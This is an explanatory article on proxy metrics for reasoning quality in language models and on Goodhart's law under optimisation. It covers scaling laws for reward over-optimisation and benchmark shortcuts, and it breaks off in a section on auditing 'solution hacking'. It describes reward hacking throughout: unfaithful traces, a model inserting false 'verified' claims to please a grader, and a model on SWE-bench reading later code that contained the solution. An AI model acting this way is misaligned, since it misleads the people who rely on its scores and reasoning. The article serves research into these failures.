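# Proxy metrics for reasoning quality in language models and what happens when they are optimised

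## What reasoning metrics stand in for, and what Goodhart's law says

A reasoning metric is a score for how well a language model reasons. A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and most current models write out some working before they answer. This working, called the chain of thought or reasoning trace, may run from one line to tens of thousands of tokens. Nobody can measure the quality of reasoning directly from a trace, so researchers use proxies: whether the final answer matches an answer key, how much probability the model gave that answer, how long the trace is, or how a second model grades the steps. These scores influence which models a laboratory releases, which answers a user sees and what models learn in training. But a score that tracks good reasoning when people only observe it can stop tracking it once they optimise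 for it, a problem economists met half a century ago with the money supply.

### Three things a reasoning score may be about

A metric's target is the property researchers want it to measure. Research on reasoning has at least three targets, and researchers do not always make clear which one they mean. The first is the model's ability to solve new problems, which shows only across many questions. The second is validity, which is whether the written steps are correct and support the conclusion. A careful reader could check this without knowing anything about the model. The third is faithfulness, which is whether the written reasoning reflects what produced the model's answer. Readers cannot judge this from the text alone, because it depends on how the text relates to the computation behind it.

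A school problem is enough to show how these differ. A box holds 12 eggs. Anna buys 3 boxes and breaks 4 eggs. How many whole eggs does she have? The answer is 32.

Suppose a model writes that 3 × 12 = 38 and that 38 − 4 = 32. Both lines are wrong, but its final answer, 32, is correct. It also answers correctly when someone changes the numbers, because its internal computation handles such problems well and doesn't use the written lines. The model has the ability to solve these problems, but its trace is neither valid nor faithful.

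Another model writes a correct derivation, 3 × 12 = 36 and 36 − 4 = 32. But this exact problem was in its training data, and the model retrieved "32" from memory and produced the derivation to go with it. It fails when the problem has 5 boxes and 7 broken eggs instead. The trace is valid, but the answer did not come from it, and the model cannot solve new problems.

Or a model may write that 3 × 12 = 36, that breaking eggs means adding them, and that 36 + 4 = 40. The second step and the answer are wrong, but the trace is still faithful, because the model did apply that rule and will apply it again next time.

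Which of these failures matters depends on the use. Someone who wants sums done may care only about ability, while someone who wants a proof cares whether it is valid, however the model found it. An auditor who reads traces to catch a model relying on a leaked answer key needs faithfulness. The neat textbook derivation is the worst of the three cases for the auditor, because it looks like evidence that the model solved the problem legitimately. The targets also differ in how much work they take to measure. Measuring ability requires problems that no model has seen, measuring validity requires someone competent to check every line, and measuring faithfulness requires experiments on the model itself.

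### Proxy metrics, and the difference between observing and optimising

A proxy metric is a score that people use in place of a target they cannot measure directly. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, gives everyday examples: test scores for education, step counts for health, and citation counts for good research. It also distinguishes several ways of building a proxy. A subset proxy includes only some of the features that matter. Other proxies include all the features but combine them too simply, for instance by adding them with equal weights because nobody knows the right ones. A correlated proxy may share no features with the target and merely tend to rise and fall with it.

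Reasoning metrics include all of these kinds of proxy. Final-answer accuracy is a subset proxy for validity, since the conclusion is only one of many lines that have to be right. A grader that marks a trace on clarity, correctness and completeness and adds up the marks has the overly simple form. Length is purely a correlated proxy, since nobody wants long reasoning for its own sake. Neth grants that proxies still let people make decisions when the true value is too complicated to measure. Without them, there would be little quantitative research on reasoning.

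People can use a proxy to observe or to optimise. To observe, they run the model and record the score without changing the model. To optimise, they use the score to choose which models or answers to keep, or to train a model. The same code can compute the score in both cases. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that researchers have lost sight of this overlap. Evaluation metrics monitor a model's performance, while reward models (models trained to score outputs, usually to predict which ones people prefer) supply the signal in training, but both take generated text and return a score for its quality. Gehrmann found that fewer than 10% of the works cited in either field came from the other. He also tested a small, three-year-old translation metric with 550 million parameters on a benchmark for reward models. It beat GPT-4o at judging difficult translations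 from English into German and into Chinese, but lost on translations into English.

The two uses apply the score to different outputs. An observer scores whatever the model happened to write. Once the score influences what the model writes, the outputs shift towards whatever scores well, including things no one considered when checking the score. Gehrmann recounts an early example from before learned reward models became common, when researchers trained text generators on metrics that count the words an output shares with a reference text. Some of the generators learned to produce text that contained the right words but was not fluent. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a trained model raises its reward in a way that does not serve the target. Divergence is the broader term for any case in which the score rises while the target stays flat or falls, whether or not training caused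 it.

### Three kinds of optimisation pressure

Optimisation pressure is how strongly people train models, or select models or outputs, for a higher score. Its mildest form is easy to overlook because no model receives the score. A team tries twenty prompts or training recipes on the same benchmark and publishes the winner. Other teams build on that winner and test their own variants on the same benchmark. Each choice adds a little pressure, which accumulates across the field over years.

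Best-of-n sampling optimises individual outputs without changing the model. The model writes n answers to a question, a scorer ranks them, and the user gets the top one. This takes n times the computation. In a post about its GPT-3-era work, OpenAI reports that this simple method can compete with much more elaborate ones. Its example is WebGPT, a system that answered questions by browsing the web. Picking the best of 64 answers beat the version that OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because 64 attempts could visit many more websites. Even picking the best of four raised human ratings significantly.

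In reinforcement learning, a reward function scores the model's answers, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. Each round starts from the updated model, often for thousands of rounds, so optimisation pressure accumulates in a way that it cannot with best-of-n.

A common version for reasoning models is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each question, the model samples a group of answers, say eight, and a reward function scores each one, for example 1 if the final answer matches the key and 0 if it does not. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation to get the answer's advantage. If two of the eight are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about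 +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update then raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest. The algorithm limits how much any one update gains from moving the model, and often adds a penalty for drifting from the starting point. When all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing. With this kind of reward, all the tokens in a trace share one advantage, so the line "3 × 12 = 38" gets the same advantage as a correct line would if the trace ends in 32.

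### Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

Several reasoning metrics come from information theory, and so does the usual yardstick for optimisation pressure itself. Three quantities are enough.

Entropy measures the uncertainty of a probability distribution. It is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, or in nats, which use natural logarithms (one bit is about 0.69 nats). Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces the entropy of another. In lecture notes for a Duke University course, Xie writes it as I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), where H(Y) is the entropy of Y and H(Y|X) is the entropy that remains, on average, once X is known. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution differs from another. For distributions p and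 q, it is the sum of p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)] over all outcomes x. Xie describes it as the inefficiency of assuming q when the true distribution is p.

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 50% on a yes-or-no question before it writes any reasoning, so the entropy of its answer is 1 bit. Half of its reasoning traces then raise "yes" to 90%, and the other half raise "no" to 90%. Given any one trace, the entropy of the answer is 0.47 bits, so the mutual information between trace and answer is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. The KL divergence of the 90/10 distribution from the 50/50 one is also 0.53 bits, because mutual information is the average KL divergence of the model's answer distribution after a trace from its distribution before. The KL divergence of the 50/50 distribution from the 90/10 one is 0.74 bits, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. None of these figures depends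 on which answer is correct, so they would be the same if every trace moved the model towards the wrong one.

KL divergence measures optimisation pressure by comparing the distribution of answers after optimisation with the distribution before it. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, which gives 0.64 nats for the best of four and grows so slowly that reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples per question. OpenAI could typically reach around 10 nats with reinforcement learning, in tasks such as summarisation, before the true objective began to fall. That figure comes from GPT-3-era models and reward models, so it is of little use for judging current systems, but the difference in scale between the two methods follows from the formula and still holds. OpenAI also cautions that "not all nats are equal", because for a small amount of KL divergence, best-of-n improves the true objective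 more efficiently than reinforcement learning does.

### Goodhart's law

The general warning about targeting a measure comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to steer inflation through an intermediate quantity, the money supply. Each country targeted the monetary aggregate (one of several definitions of "money") that had until then kept the most stable relation to national income, and hence to inflation. By 1975 many of those relations had broken down. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account by the law's originator that a central-banking blog reproduces without naming him, says that the oil shock and the property boom and bust would have loosened such relations anyway, but that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the aggregates that the banks had targeted.

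Goodhart's law holds that a statistical pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, included it in a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia published the conference volumes in 1976, and its bibliography lists this paper as the first reference to the law. The reprint in *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984) is more accessible. By Goodhart's own account, the law was a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis, so it would be wrong to cite it as a proven result.

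The same account gives two reasons why a relation tends to break down once it becomes a target. First, people change their behaviour to meet the target. Economists also know this from the Lucas critique, the argument that relations estimated under one policy may not hold under another. Second, the authorities that set a target want to show that they have met it, so they may adjust their own conduct or ignore others' manipulation of the figure. A laboratory that publishes benchmark scores for its own models faces much the same temptation.

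The popular wording of Goodhart's law came later. In *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 article on audit in British universities, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". She was condensing a remark made the year before by Keith Hoskin, a scholar of accounting. She used degree results as an example, arguing that the more everybody expects an upper-second degree, the less it distinguishes one student from another.

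Neither wording predicts that the target gets worse. In Strathern's example, the students may know more than their predecessors, less, or the same, but an employer can no longer tell which from their grades. With reasoning metrics, too, whether the score still measures anything is a separate question from whether the models have improved. A benchmark can lose most of its value as a measure while models really do become better at mathematics.

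### Four ways for a proxy to fail

"Goodhart's law" covers several mechanisms, and the standard classification of them is Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (2018). They say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. In their basic model, a regulator (anyone who selects or controls by a metric) cares about a goal G but can see only a metric M, so the regulator keeps the cases where M exceeds a threshold.

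In the regressional variant, M equals G plus random noise, so selecting for a high M selects for both high G and favourable noise. Suppose a team tests twenty versions of a model on 100 mathematics questions each. If every version had a true success rate of 70% on such questions and luck was independent, the best of the twenty would still score about 78 or 79. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that every inexact metric has this problem. This is also the least harmful variant. The version with the top score is still a sensible pick, since the noise does not make it worse than the others, but its score is likely to overstate its ability.

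Extremal effects are more serious. A relation between proxy and goal that holds in ordinary cases may fail at extreme values of the proxy, either because people fitted too simple a rule to a narrow range or because the relation itself changes past some boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. Confidence, used as a reasoning metric, can fail in a similar way. Suppose a model's ordinary answers are more often right when their entropy is low. If developers then train hard for low entropy, the model could reach the extreme by giving the same answer with near certainty to every question, which is nothing like the cases that produced the original correlation.

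Causal effects arise when the regulator intervenes on a system instead of choosing among the cases it offers. A teacher who alters the marks in the register, for example, raises the metric without improving what students have learned. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studies increasingly hard optimisation against a learned reward model, uses answer length as its example. Length and quality may be correlated because both depend on how informative the answer is. A reward model can then learn length as a feature, and optimising against it yields longer answers that are no better. Picking the longest of ten answers that a model has already written will probably yield a more informative one, because informativeness still affects length among those ten, but training the model for length lets it pad its answers. Manheim and Garrabrant therefore reserve the causal label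 for interventions and class mistakes about causes under pure selection as regressional or extremal. The 2022 study applies the label to selection too, and says the effect should look much like the regressional one in its experiments.

The adversarial variant needs a second party with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate it with the (supposedly historical) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. Formally, the incentive adds the regulator's metric to the agent's existing goals, and the agent finds a way to raise the metric that the regulator had not considered. Reinforcement learning against a learned grader of reasoning steps has a similar structure. A model might learn that a sentence such as "each step above has been verified" raises the grade, and write it whether or not any checking took place. It is debatable whether this is fully adversarial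 or an extremal failure of the grader that training happened to find, and the answer depends on whether the model has anything that can properly be called a goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left the variant out because its models were not powerful enough for adversarial strategies. It warned that its curves might stop holding once models were, which is a reason for caution in applying results from 2022 to much stronger systems.

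*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to the earlier essay that introduced the four categories, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that "regressional" does not feel like what the original law was about. Both complaints have some force. In the 1970s Goodhart saw behaviour change in response to control, which differs from one of twenty model versions scoring highest by luck. The labels are still useful for reasoning metrics because the mechanisms need different checks. A fresh set of questions exposes a lucky score, but it does not help with a trace that a model has fitted to its grader.

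### The families of reasoning metric

Each common metric measures only a small part of what a model does, and few were designed with all three targets in mind. In the table, a counterfactual edit is a deliberate change that researchers make to see whether the answer changes with it.

| Family | What goes into the score | Target that researchers hope it tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Final-answer accuracy | The final answer and a reference answer | Ability to solve new problems |
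| Mutual information | Probabilities that link question, reasoning and answer | Validity or faithfulness, depending on the version |
| Confidence and entropy | The model's own output probabilities | Ability, where no reference answer exists |
| Length | The number of tokens in the trace | Ability, by way of effort |
| Counterfactual sensitivity | The change in the answer after an edit to the reasoning | Faithfulness |
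| Counterfactual mention test | Whether the trace mentions an inserted piece of input that changed the answer | Faithfulness |
| Learned graders, including process reward models (models trained to score single steps) | The text of the steps, which a second model marks | Validity |

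## How selecting on a score separates it from its target

Every metric in that table can be written as M = G + error, where M is the score, G is the target, and the error is whatever the score adds or leaves out. Once G and M are on the same scale, this equation is true by definition, so we can't predict anything from it alone. The effect of selection on G depends on how large the errors can get and whether they depend on G.

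### Independent, normal errors

Suppose a model writes 100 answers to a question. Their true quality G follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and a grader adds an independent error with the same distribution. The scores then have variance 2, or a standard deviation of 1.41. The largest of 100 normal draws lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring answer has an expected score of 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55. Quality and error have equal variance, so each accounts for half of this expected score. The highest-scoring answer therefore has an expected G of only about 1.77, and the rest of its expected score comes from grader error.

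This is still a useful gain, since a random answer has an expected G of 0 and even a perfect grader's pick would have an expected G of only 2.51. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the general rule for a normal target with an independent normal error. The expected gain in G is the score's excess over its average multiplied by Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(error)). If the error had variance 3, this fraction would be a quarter, and the best of 100 answers would have an expected score of 5.02 and an expected G of 1.25.

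The share doesn't depend on the strength of selection. With equal variances, the highest-scoring of 10,000 answers has an expected G of 2.72, compared with 1.77 for the highest-scoring of 100. Under these assumptions the score always overstates the gain, but more selection never lowers expected G. This is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, and it cannot make the target rise and then fall.

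### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Suppose the grader's error is never below 1 and exceeds any larger x with probability 1/x². It then exceeds 10 in one answer in a hundred and 100 in one in ten thousand. G is still normal and practically never reaches 9, so an answer that scores above 100 almost certainly has a huge error. Because the error is independent of G, such answers are on average about as good as any others.

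The table compares how the two kinds of error behave as the cutoff rises, when every answer scoring above it is kept. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the KL divergence for this kind of selection as minus the logarithm of the share of answers kept.

| Share of answers kept | KL divergence (nats) | Average G, normal error | Average G, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 0 |
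| 17% | 1.8 | 1.05 | 0.84 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 1.88 | 0.2 |
| 0.01% | 9.2 | 2.80 | 0.02 |

With the heavy-tailed error, mild selection helps almost as much as before, but severe selection removes nearly all of the gain. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove the general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is independent of the target and its tail is sufficiently heavier than the target's, the average target among the selected outputs returns to its value without selection as the cutoff rises. If the error's tail is light enough and the target has no upper limit, the average target grows without limit.

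Developers often penalise KL divergence from the starting model in the hope of staying where the reward is accurate. This can fail when the reward is heavy-tailed. In the example above, a model could produce answers scoring above 10,000 one time in a thousand. That would raise its average score by about 20 and its KL divergence by about 0.01 nats, without changing average quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that such models exist for any heavy-tailed reward, however small the allowed KL divergence. They do not prove that training finds them, and they think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both keep growing.

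There is little evidence so far on whether real graders have heavy-tailed errors, but it is mildly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger one's scores for text written by a chat model looked roughly normal, although its scores for random strings of tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for inputs with extreme rewards. Using the best of these in 1% of cases would have required more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. Light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed, and tests of two reward models in 2024 are weak evidence about the graders in use now.

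A reward with an upper limit removes the problem of heavy tails. Final-answer accuracy has such a limit because it is always 0 or 1, but it violates the other assumption, independence. Let G be 1 if the trace is valid and 0 if not. If the answer key is right, a valid trace always scores 1 and has no error. Only an invalid trace can have an error of +1, by reaching the right answer through wrong steps.

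### Errors that depend on the target

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where over-optimising the metric is useless for the goal, from a strong one, where it is harmful. They show that which law applies depends on the tail of the error. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence and add a benign case. They model optimisation as raising a cutoff on M, and examine the average of G and its correlation with M above that cutoff.

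In the benign case, the correlation falls to zero but G still approaches its maximum. In the weak case, the average of G stays below some level that is lower than G's maximum. In the strong case, the average of G falls to G's minimum.

The benign case occurs with normally distributed errors. Scores above a high cutoff bunch just over it, so they barely distinguish the selected candidates from one another, even though the group as a whole is excellent. A team that finds no correlation between benchmark score and quality among the top ten models therefore hasn't shown that selecting on the benchmark did any harm.

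For jointly normal G and error, Majka and El-Mhamdi find that the average of G among answers scoring above a high cutoff m is about m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c), where a is the variance of G, b is the variance of the error and c is their covariance. If a = 2, b = 1 and c = 0, G makes up about two thirds of the score on average. With c = 0.5, its share falls to 62.5%, because good answers also tend to have positive errors, which make up more of the score. With c = −0.5, its share rises to 75%. The formula assumes a > b, which guarantees that a + c is positive. Without that condition, a + c could be negative, and selecting for a high score M would lower G. But M and G would then be negatively correlated even before selection, so nobody would adopt M as a proxy.

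In their example of the strong case, G follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, and very large errors become more likely as G gets smaller. Raising the cutoff therefore selects the worst outputs, those with the lowest G. If the smallest possible error is 1 and the shape parameter of the error's tail is 2, a cutoff of 100 lowers the average of G to about 0.01. With a shape parameter of 3, which means a lighter tail, the average falls to about 0.0001. The lighter tail lowers G more here, although the independent case would suggest the opposite.

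Majka and El-Mhamdi built this distribution to make a mathematical point and did not fit it to any grader. But a reasoning grader could plausibly have similar errors. If it gave its most inflated marks to traces made up entirely of confident filler, its errors would grow as validity shrank.

### Over-optimisation curves and the "gold" reward model

To measure divergence, researchers need to know both G and M, but human ratings are expensive to collect at every level of optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton instead used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, treating its score as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. Then they optimised a language model against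 each proxy and tracked the gold score.

They wrote R for the gold score, with the starting model's average set to zero, and d for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the starting model. Two curves fitted the results:

- best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The OpenAI team fitted the constants α and β separately for each method. Their values depend on factors such as the proxy's size and the amount of data used to train it. Roughly, α is how fast the gold score rises at first, and β is how strongly it bends back down. The team attributed most of β to extremal failures, in which optimisation takes answers outside the range on which the proxy was trained.

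For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, with natural logarithms, the score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. The team fitted the best-of-n curve on samples up to n = 1,000 and then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. They were less confident in the reinforcement learning formula near the start of training, where its slope is infinite.

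Larger proxies and more training data both gave higher gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Penalising KL divergence worked no better than stopping early.

The set-up is limited by the age of its models and by its inability to detect errors that the gold and proxy models share. The gold model is itself a proxy for what people want, so an answer that both models overrate counts as a success. Shared errors are plausible because the two models had the same architecture.

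Later work has found the same rise and fall but has not settled which equation describes it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In place of a gold score, it used how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well.

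Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, explain the early part of the curve. The best of n draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean when n is large, and the KL divergence of best-of-n is about ln n, so the gain grows like the square root of the KL divergence. They prove that, for normally distributed gold rewards, no method can achieve a larger gain at a given KL divergence. They also prove that the data limit the gain. Regardless of how much optimisation is applied, the gain cannot grow faster than roughly the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to build the proxy.

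Aouad and colleagues tested the data limit with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score. The logarithm alone explained 99.0%, so that experiment barely distinguishes the two, though the square root fit better in the tests on larger proxies. Returns diminish quickly under either formula. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but the square root of its logarithm by only 1.4. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the allowed KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Their experiments used no reinforcement learning or human labels, and only reweighted or selected answers that a fixed model had already written.

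### Why the true reward first rises and then falls

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the turn geometrically, without relying on noise. They study small environments with a finite number of states and actions. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state (for a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token). For each policy, they list how often it takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. Each list is a point in space, and the points for all policies fill a solid with flat faces. Every reward function is linear on this solid, so it rises fastest in one fixed direction.

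The two-dimensional version is a walk across a floor. The proxy is how far north the walker gets, and the true reward rises fastest in a direction 60 degrees east of north. The walker goes 10 metres north, which adds 10 to the proxy and 5 to the true reward, and then reaches a wall that runs from south-east to north-west. To get further north, the walker follows the wall north-west. Another 10 metres adds 7.1 to the proxy but takes 2.6 off the true reward. The true reward fell because the wall blocked every movement that would have raised both quantities, even though the proxy was no less accurate than before.

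In the full problem, optimisation hits one face after another, and each one turns it further from the proxy's direction. The true reward is therefore more likely to fall as optimisation pressure increases, though a smaller angle between the proxy and the true reward reduces that risk.

Karwowski and colleagues measure the fall in true reward by the normalised drop height. They rescale the true reward so that the worst policy gets 0 and the best gets 1, then subtract the true reward at full optimisation from the highest true reward at any level of optimisation pressure. If the true reward peaks at 0.8 and ends at 0.5, the drop height is 0.3. A drop height of zero means the true reward never fell below an earlier peak.

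The true reward dropped in 19.3% of 30,400 combinations of environment, reward and proxy. The environments included grids, random transition tables and trees, and the proxies were mixtures of the true reward and a second, random reward. The percentage depends on those choices and isn't an estimate of how often training a language model goes wrong. It does show that drops are common, though they don't happen in most cases, even when the proxy is wrong.

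The same geometry gives a rule for when to stop optimising. If developers know that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, they can track how much proxy reward each step gains per unit of distance and stop when this falls below sin θ times the steepest possible gain. In the floor example, θ is 60 degrees and sin θ is 0.87. The gain per metre falls from 1 to 0.71 at the wall, so the walker stops there and keeps the 5 points of true reward. In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop in true reward.

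The rule also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it has to guard against every true reward within the angle θ, including ones that would have kept rising. If the true reward had pointed 60 degrees west of north, following the wall would have added 9.7 points, and the rule would have lost them. The guarantee disappears if the real angle is larger than θ, and there is no obvious way to measure the angle between, say, trace length and validity.

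### Unhackable proxies

Stopping early would be unnecessary if developers could find a proxy that is safe at any level of optimisation. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when such a proxy exists. They call two reward functions hackable on a set of policies if they rank some two policies in the set in strictly opposite order, and unhackable otherwise. A reward is trivial on the set if it gives every policy there the same value. Two rewards are equivalent if they rank the policies in the set in the same order.

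Their main theorem states that on any set of policies that contains an open set, two non-trivial rewards can be unhackable only if they are equivalent. A set contains an open set if it includes at least one policy along with every policy that differs from it by a small enough change in action probabilities. The set of all policies qualifies, as do the set of policies within some fixed margin of the best and the set of nearly deterministic policies. On these sets, if raising the proxy never lowers the target, the proxy must either rank the policies exactly as the target does or give them all the same score. The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states and actions and to rewards that depend only on the current state and action.

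Finite sets of policies behave differently. Skalse and colleagues use the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. If the robot can only clean a room or leave it, a proxy that counts just the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because raising the proxy score never lowers the true score, though it may not raise it either. If the robot can also choose at random, the proxy becomes hackable. Cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and has a true score of 1, while cleaning only the attic half the time scores 0.5 on both, so switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy score and lowers the true score.

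Skalse and colleagues prove that on a finite set of policies, every reward has at least one unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the proof also needs to assume that the lists of how often each policy takes each action do not all lie on a single straight line. The correction affects only the case where they do, because two non-trivial rewards along a line either rise in the same direction and are equivalent, or rise in opposite directions and are hackable.

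Language models fall between the two results. They choose tokens at random and training adjusts their probabilities continuously, which resembles the first case. But a model has far more possible contexts than parameters, so it cannot vary its behaviour independently in every context, and the policies that one network can represent do not contain an open set in the theorem's sense. Skalse and colleagues show that only some infinite sets without an open set allow unhackable proxies. The theorem is therefore a strong reason not to assume that a reasoning metric is safe, but it doesn't prove that a particular model will exploit one.

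That definition also concerns what could happen, so a pair of rewards is hackable if they rank any two policies in opposite order, even if training would never reach those policies. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a less strict definition, under which reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy ends up with a lower true reward than the policy it started from. On the best-of-n curve, that happens only after the gold score has fallen back to zero, at four times the KL divergence of the peak. Two teams could therefore disagree about whether the same run shows reward hacking if one measures from the peak and the other from the start.

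### Predicting where a metric turns

None of these results lets a developer calculate the turning point of a reasoning metric in advance. The curves depend on α and β, which researchers obtain by measuring the true score during optimisation. The stopping rule requires a limit on the angle between proxy and target. The results on tails depend on the distribution of errors among outputs that the model still rarely produces. A turning point found with one optimisation method also does not apply to another, because the true score peaks at very different KL divergences under best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

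For reasoning there is usually no gold model, and checking the target directly takes too much work to repeat at every update. A team that rewards low entropy knows from the theory that its model's reasoning could get worse while the reward goes up, but can't use the theory to predict whether that will happen after a hundred updates, after ten thousand, or not at all.

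## Final-answer accuracy as a measure of reasoning

Final-answer accuracy, the share of questions on which a model's answer matches the answer key, is the default measure of reasoning because a program can check for a match easily and reliably. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, chose olympiad problems with short answers for this reason. Equivalent answers can still be written differently, such as "all real numbers except −4" and a union of two intervals, so they had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare the model's answers with the key. It agreed with human graders on 791 of 800 answers. Grading whole proofs was much harder. The same model sometimes missed high-level logical errors even when given a reference solution and marking guidelines, and the team relied on human experts for its main results on proofs.

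Researchers also use accuracy to validate most other metrics. Those who propose confidence or trace length as a proxy usually support it by showing that right answers score higher on it, or that training on it raises accuracy. Any weakness in accuracy therefore carries over to those metrics. If many of the right answers on a benchmark are guesses, a metric can predict correctness well just because it tracks which questions are easy to guess.

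### Right answers without the intended reasoning

The simplest way for a model to answer correctly without reasoning is to have memorised the answer. Popular benchmarks are public, so their questions and answers can end up in the model's training data, which researchers call contamination.

A model can also reach correct answers by guessing, which works best when there are few possible answers. A model that can solve 60% of a set of four-option questions and picks at random on the rest will score about 70%. If it can also rule out two options on every question it cannot solve, it will score about 80%. The problem is worse for yes-or-no questions. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) asks models whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, and warns that a model can reach deceptively high accuracy by answering "yes" too often.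 It therefore requires every "yes" to come with an assignment of true and false values, which a program checks. Other benchmark designers choose answers that are hard to guess. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes this about FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

Having many possible answers does not stop a model from guessing correctly if it can check its guesses. A question asking for the roots of a quadratic equation is meant to test the quadratic formula, but a model can try whole numbers until one satisfies the equation.

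Finally, the answer may already be in the prompt or the working environment. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench, for instance, Claude Sonnet 4 looked at later versions of the code, which contained the solution.

### Shortcuts on frontier science benchmarks

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurement of such shortcuts so far. The Alibaba team collected 3,528 solutions by eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Kimi-K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. The problems came from mathematics, physics and chemistry competitions and from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and did not mention shortcuts.

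They call a shortcut "solution hacking" when the answer is right but, at an essential step, the model uses search, guessing, recall or unsupported assertion instead of the ability the problem is meant to test. A solution can still use a different method from the reference solution, or try candidates if that is an accepted method and it covers all of them. In one of their chemistry examples, the model acceptably derives an equation linking the masses of a salt's components, tries iron, and uses the equation to rule out the alternatives. In another, which is solution hacking, it recalls thallium sulphate and checks that it is 81% metal by mass, but never computes the figures for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%).

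The boundary between shortcuts and valid reasoning is not always so clear. In the main mathematics example used by Ren and colleagues, a model has to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It takes the sixth root, tests the odd numbers nearby and multiplies candidates until the product matches. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it bypasses the intended number theory. But a whole number has only one prime factorisation, so the match proves that the answer is correct. By the definitions used here, the solution is valid, and it would work on any similar problem. Some of the solutions flagged in the audit therefore depart from the method the question-setter had in mind, which matters less to someone who wants the answer than to someone testing a particular skill.

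#### How reliable the audit is

GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro audited the solutions. They had access to the problem and the solution but not the reference answer. Solutions were flagged by majority vote. No model judged its own solutions, so both of the other models had to agree to flag them.

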